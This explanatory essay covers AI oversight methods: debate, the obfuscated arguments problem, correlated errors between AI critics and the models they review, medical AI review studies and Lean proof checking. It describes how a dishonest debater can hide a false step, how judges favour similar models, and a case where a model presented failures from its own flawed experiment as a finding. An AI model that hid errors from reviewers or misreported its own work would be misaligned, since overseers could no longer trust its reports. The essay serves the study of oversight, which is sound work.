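Debate gives a second AI a reason to look for faults. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who rewards the more convincing system. They hoped a lie would be easier to refute than to defend. For the treatment plan, one debater would argue that it is safe and the other that it is not. The debater arguing against the plan needs to name only one dangerous interaction, and the judge can then examine that interaction instead of the whole plan.

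Experiments have found that debate helps most when the judge lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate again did better than letting the judge answer directly. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed. Specialists who can read an AI's entire plan are closer to this second situation, because they lack training rather than access to the text.

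For long arguments, debater A can split the question into smaller questions and answer each one. Debater B chooses an answer to contest, A splits that question in turn, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. The method works only if B can tell which answer is wrong.

A dishonest debater can make this practically impossible, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains it with an example from earlier work by Beth Barnes. Debater A claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. To support the claim, A divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these statements are true and one is false, but finding the false one means finding the factor, which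 neither debater can do in any reasonable time.

B may well know that A is wrong, since a computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But B has to guess which range to contest, with a one in ten chance of being right. If A splits that range into ten, and then splits B's next choice into ten again, B's chance of reaching the false statement is one in 1,000. The judge therefore sees A win almost every time, much as if A had been telling the truth.

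The 2025 paper changes B's task so that B no longer loses merely because nobody can locate the mistake. A still divides the question, but B now estimates the probability that each of A's answers is correct, and A has to dispute one of the estimates. In the example, B could give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. A cannot tell which range is the exception either, so A has no good basis for arguing that any estimate is too high or too low. If A hides the error again one round later, B's probability is off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of pieces in each split. With ten pieces, that is one percentage point.

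This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters. It assumes *stability*, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not change the final answer. Some questions are not stable. In the kidney operation described earlier, swaps between left and right cancel in pairs, so one wrong part reverses the answer.

Debate can also miss cross-field errors. Suppose A argues that the three-drug plan is safe because the heart treatment and the joint treatment are each acceptable. B has no false answer to contest, and accurate estimates for both would be close to 100%. B can expose the mistake only if the rules let B challenge how A divided the question, for example by insisting on a third statement that the treatments are safe together. A debate about the whole plan can check the combination, but a debate that splits the plan by profession has the same weakness as split review unless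 someone also examines the split.

### When the critic makes the same mistakes

All these methods rely on the second AI detecting something the first one missed. If both were trained on similar text in similar ways, they may overlook the same interaction.

Researchers measure this overlap by how much more often two models are right or wrong together than chance would predict. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. *Error consistency* is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points on which they also match. A value of 0 means their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they always fail together.

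If a model and its critic are each wrong on 10% of questions and have an error consistency of 0.5, they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions. Each is wrong alone on 4.5%, so both are wrong on 5.5%. The critic therefore fails on 55% of the questions that the first model gets wrong. A hospital that tested the critic by itself might expect it to catch nine out of ten errors, but it would catch fewer than half.

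Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for whether models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are. They then had nine language models judge answers from many others, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, one version of Alibaba's Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a model from Meta's Llama family correct on 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model answered 51% of questions correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

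More capable models tend to be more alike, so Goel and colleagues also adjusted for accuracy. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received remained for all nine judges, at 0.35 to 0.65. Judges also favoured similar models from other companies, so choosing a critic from a different developer reduces the problem but may not remove it.

The researchers also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, AI critics will become less independent of the models they review just as those models' mistakes become harder for people to notice. However, the models date from before 2025, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. The results are also correlations. To show that similarity causes the favouritism, researchers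 would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody can easily do.

Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues used small models' answers to train larger ones on 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where teacher and student had made different mistakes. A less capable critic that makes different mistakes from the author may therefore contribute something that a stronger copy of the author cannot. Human specialists are also likely to make different mistakes from an AI, which is a reason to keep them involved even after an AI surpasses them on tests of their own subject.

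Recent models have versions of this problem too. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded leading models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake involved both the design of the experiment and the interpretation of its results. Someone who read only the results would have seen a real pattern in the data, and GPT-6 Astra did not question the design it had chosen.

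In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a pharmacist corrects an AI's plan, the organisation should therefore not ask the same AI to decide whether the correction is an improvement.

### Models that review medical advice

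The most direct test in medicine is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It uses real electronic consultations from Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, nephrology (kidney medicine) and neurology. For each case, they listed the actions a doctor might take, 4,249 across all the cases, and several specialists rated how much good or harm each action would do. The researchers could then score an AI's advice by which actions it recommended and which it left out.

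Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. Tools that search medical sources before they answer made the fewest errors.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test or treatment that the AI should have recommended but did not. Split review can miss these errors because a missing item has no section, so no reviewer receives it. If a plan starts an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic but never mentions a blood test for the kidneys, the cardiologist and the rheumatologist may each receive a part with nothing wrong in it. Wu and colleagues add that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

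The researchers then tried three ways for AI models to check one another. A model could revise its own answer, a second model could revise the first one's, or a model could act as integrator, combining answers that several others had given separately. Teams did not always do better than the best single model, and a poorly chosen team could do worse than one of its members alone. Teams did better when a strong model had the final say. Teams with models from different companies also did better than models from one company that reviewed their own work, as one would expect if models from different companies make less similar mistakes.

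Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and use whatever they liked for two. Access to AI improved their plans, but leading models working alone still scored higher. Physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. They often left out its good recommendations, much as the pharmacists' recommendations in OPERAM did not always reach the final plan. Adding everything GPT-5.4 suggested to the physicians' plans would have produced higher-scoring plans than either the physicians or the AI wrote.

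The study shows that a second model can reduce harm, but not that it does so by finding conflicts between fields. Each case began as a question to one specialty. The specialists rated actions one by one, and the researchers say their rules for linked options, such as two equivalent antibiotics, simplify how decisions depend on one another in real care. The scores separate omissions from harmful recommendations, and mild errors from severe ones, but they don't show how many errors arose only from a combination of actions. The improvement could have come mostly from models filling in each other's missing advice within a single field.

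Researchers could test this by adding AI critics to the trial with planted errors proposed earlier. One group of specialists would work without an AI, another with a critic from the company that made the original system, and a third with a critic from a different company. If the critics helped mainly with errors within a single field, the organisation would still need another way to check the combinations.

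### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians can check a whole proof and its parts together in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The author writes every definition and step in a form that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel then confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what the author has already proved.

Lean also checks the places where fields meet. Suppose a proof in geometry uses a theorem from algebra that holds only for finite groups. Lean rejects the proof unless the author also proves that the group in question is finite, so the check doesn't depend on a human reviewer who knows both subjects. This is assume-guarantee reasoning in which every result is listed with all its assumptions, and an author can combine two results only after someone has proved that the assumptions hold.

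A proof with a cross-field error in its reasoning therefore fails. But Lean cannot determine whether the theorem it has checked is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number 3 or greater. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but covers all the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, although no proof of it could pass.

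People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is too weak is harder to notice, because its proof passes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper, for example, offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary in the paper. A reader who saw that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume that the check covered the conjecture.

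Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Lean checks the proof, but people still have to check that the final statement is the intended one, and to understand it they would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. This is demanding, but much less work than checking the proof themselves.

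### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

The review of OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory shows what checking involves when a question spans two fields. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In 2026, OpenAI gave a computer-checked proof that it is to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. The committee withheld the proof from the public while examining it.

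In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the written explanation. The committee did not need to verify the argument line by line. A mathematician could confirm that the code defines a consistent object, but judging whether that object is the theory physicists mean requires knowledge of physics.

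Douglas and colleagues describe such a gap in their statement of November 25. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered had a valid proof, but it was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on, which proof checkers do not test for.

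The committee resembles a good integrator in several ways. Its members knew both fields, and one of them, Arthur Jaffe, had helped write the official description of the prize problem that the proof addresses. They could set their own requirements as well as comment on what OpenAI had submitted. Their question was also narrow, because the computer had already dealt with everything else. Even so, the five leading experts needed weeks to review one result.

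### Why advice has no theorem to check

A hospital cannot use Lean to check a treatment plan, because nobody has written down the conditions the plan would have to satisfy. Someone would first need to define "safe" for a patient whose drugs each carry some risk. A 1% chance of kidney injury may be acceptable if the alternative is constant pain, but not if paracetamol would work just as well.

Whether a care plan is good depends partly on what the patient wants. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary in which two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, argue that deciding how to manage a patient's care cannot be reduced to a "correct" answer, because it means choosing which risks that patient should accept. Guidelines come from trials whose participants often differ from real patients, who may have several diseases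 or want something other than what the trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," the physicians write, "and someone must answer for that deviation." A checker that enforced the guidelines would therefore reject some of the best plans.

Medicine also has nothing like a set of axioms. A proof in Lean rests on a few assumptions that mathematicians have agreed on. A proof that the three-drug plan is safe would have to rest on facts about drugs and kidneys, and the studies of that combination differ on which of the drugs interact. The computer could confirm that a conclusion follows from one study's figures, but not that the figures apply to this patient.

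Formal rules can still check parts of a plan. A hospital can easily program its system to reject any plan that combines an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an NSAID, or that exceeds the daily limit for paracetamol. Such a rule would have caught the example that introduced this problem. It checks the combination directly, works at any hour and doesn't depend on a reviewer who may assume that a colleague has already looked.

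Hospitals have used rules like these for decades, and doctors often override the warnings when a rule cannot take account of the patient. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of systems that warn doctors about interactions, allergies and doses, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of these overrides were reasonable because the doctor already knew about the risk or was monitoring it, but doctors who dismiss most warnings can also dismiss an important one.

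An AI critic could filter such warnings by reading the patient's kidney tests, seeing that the NSAID is for three days rather than three months, and passing on only the warnings that apply. The hospital would then be relying again on the critic's judgement about which warnings to hold back. It could limit that risk by keeping fixed rules that no AI can override for the most dangerous combinations, and by having a pharmacist check a random sample of the warnings the critic dismissed.
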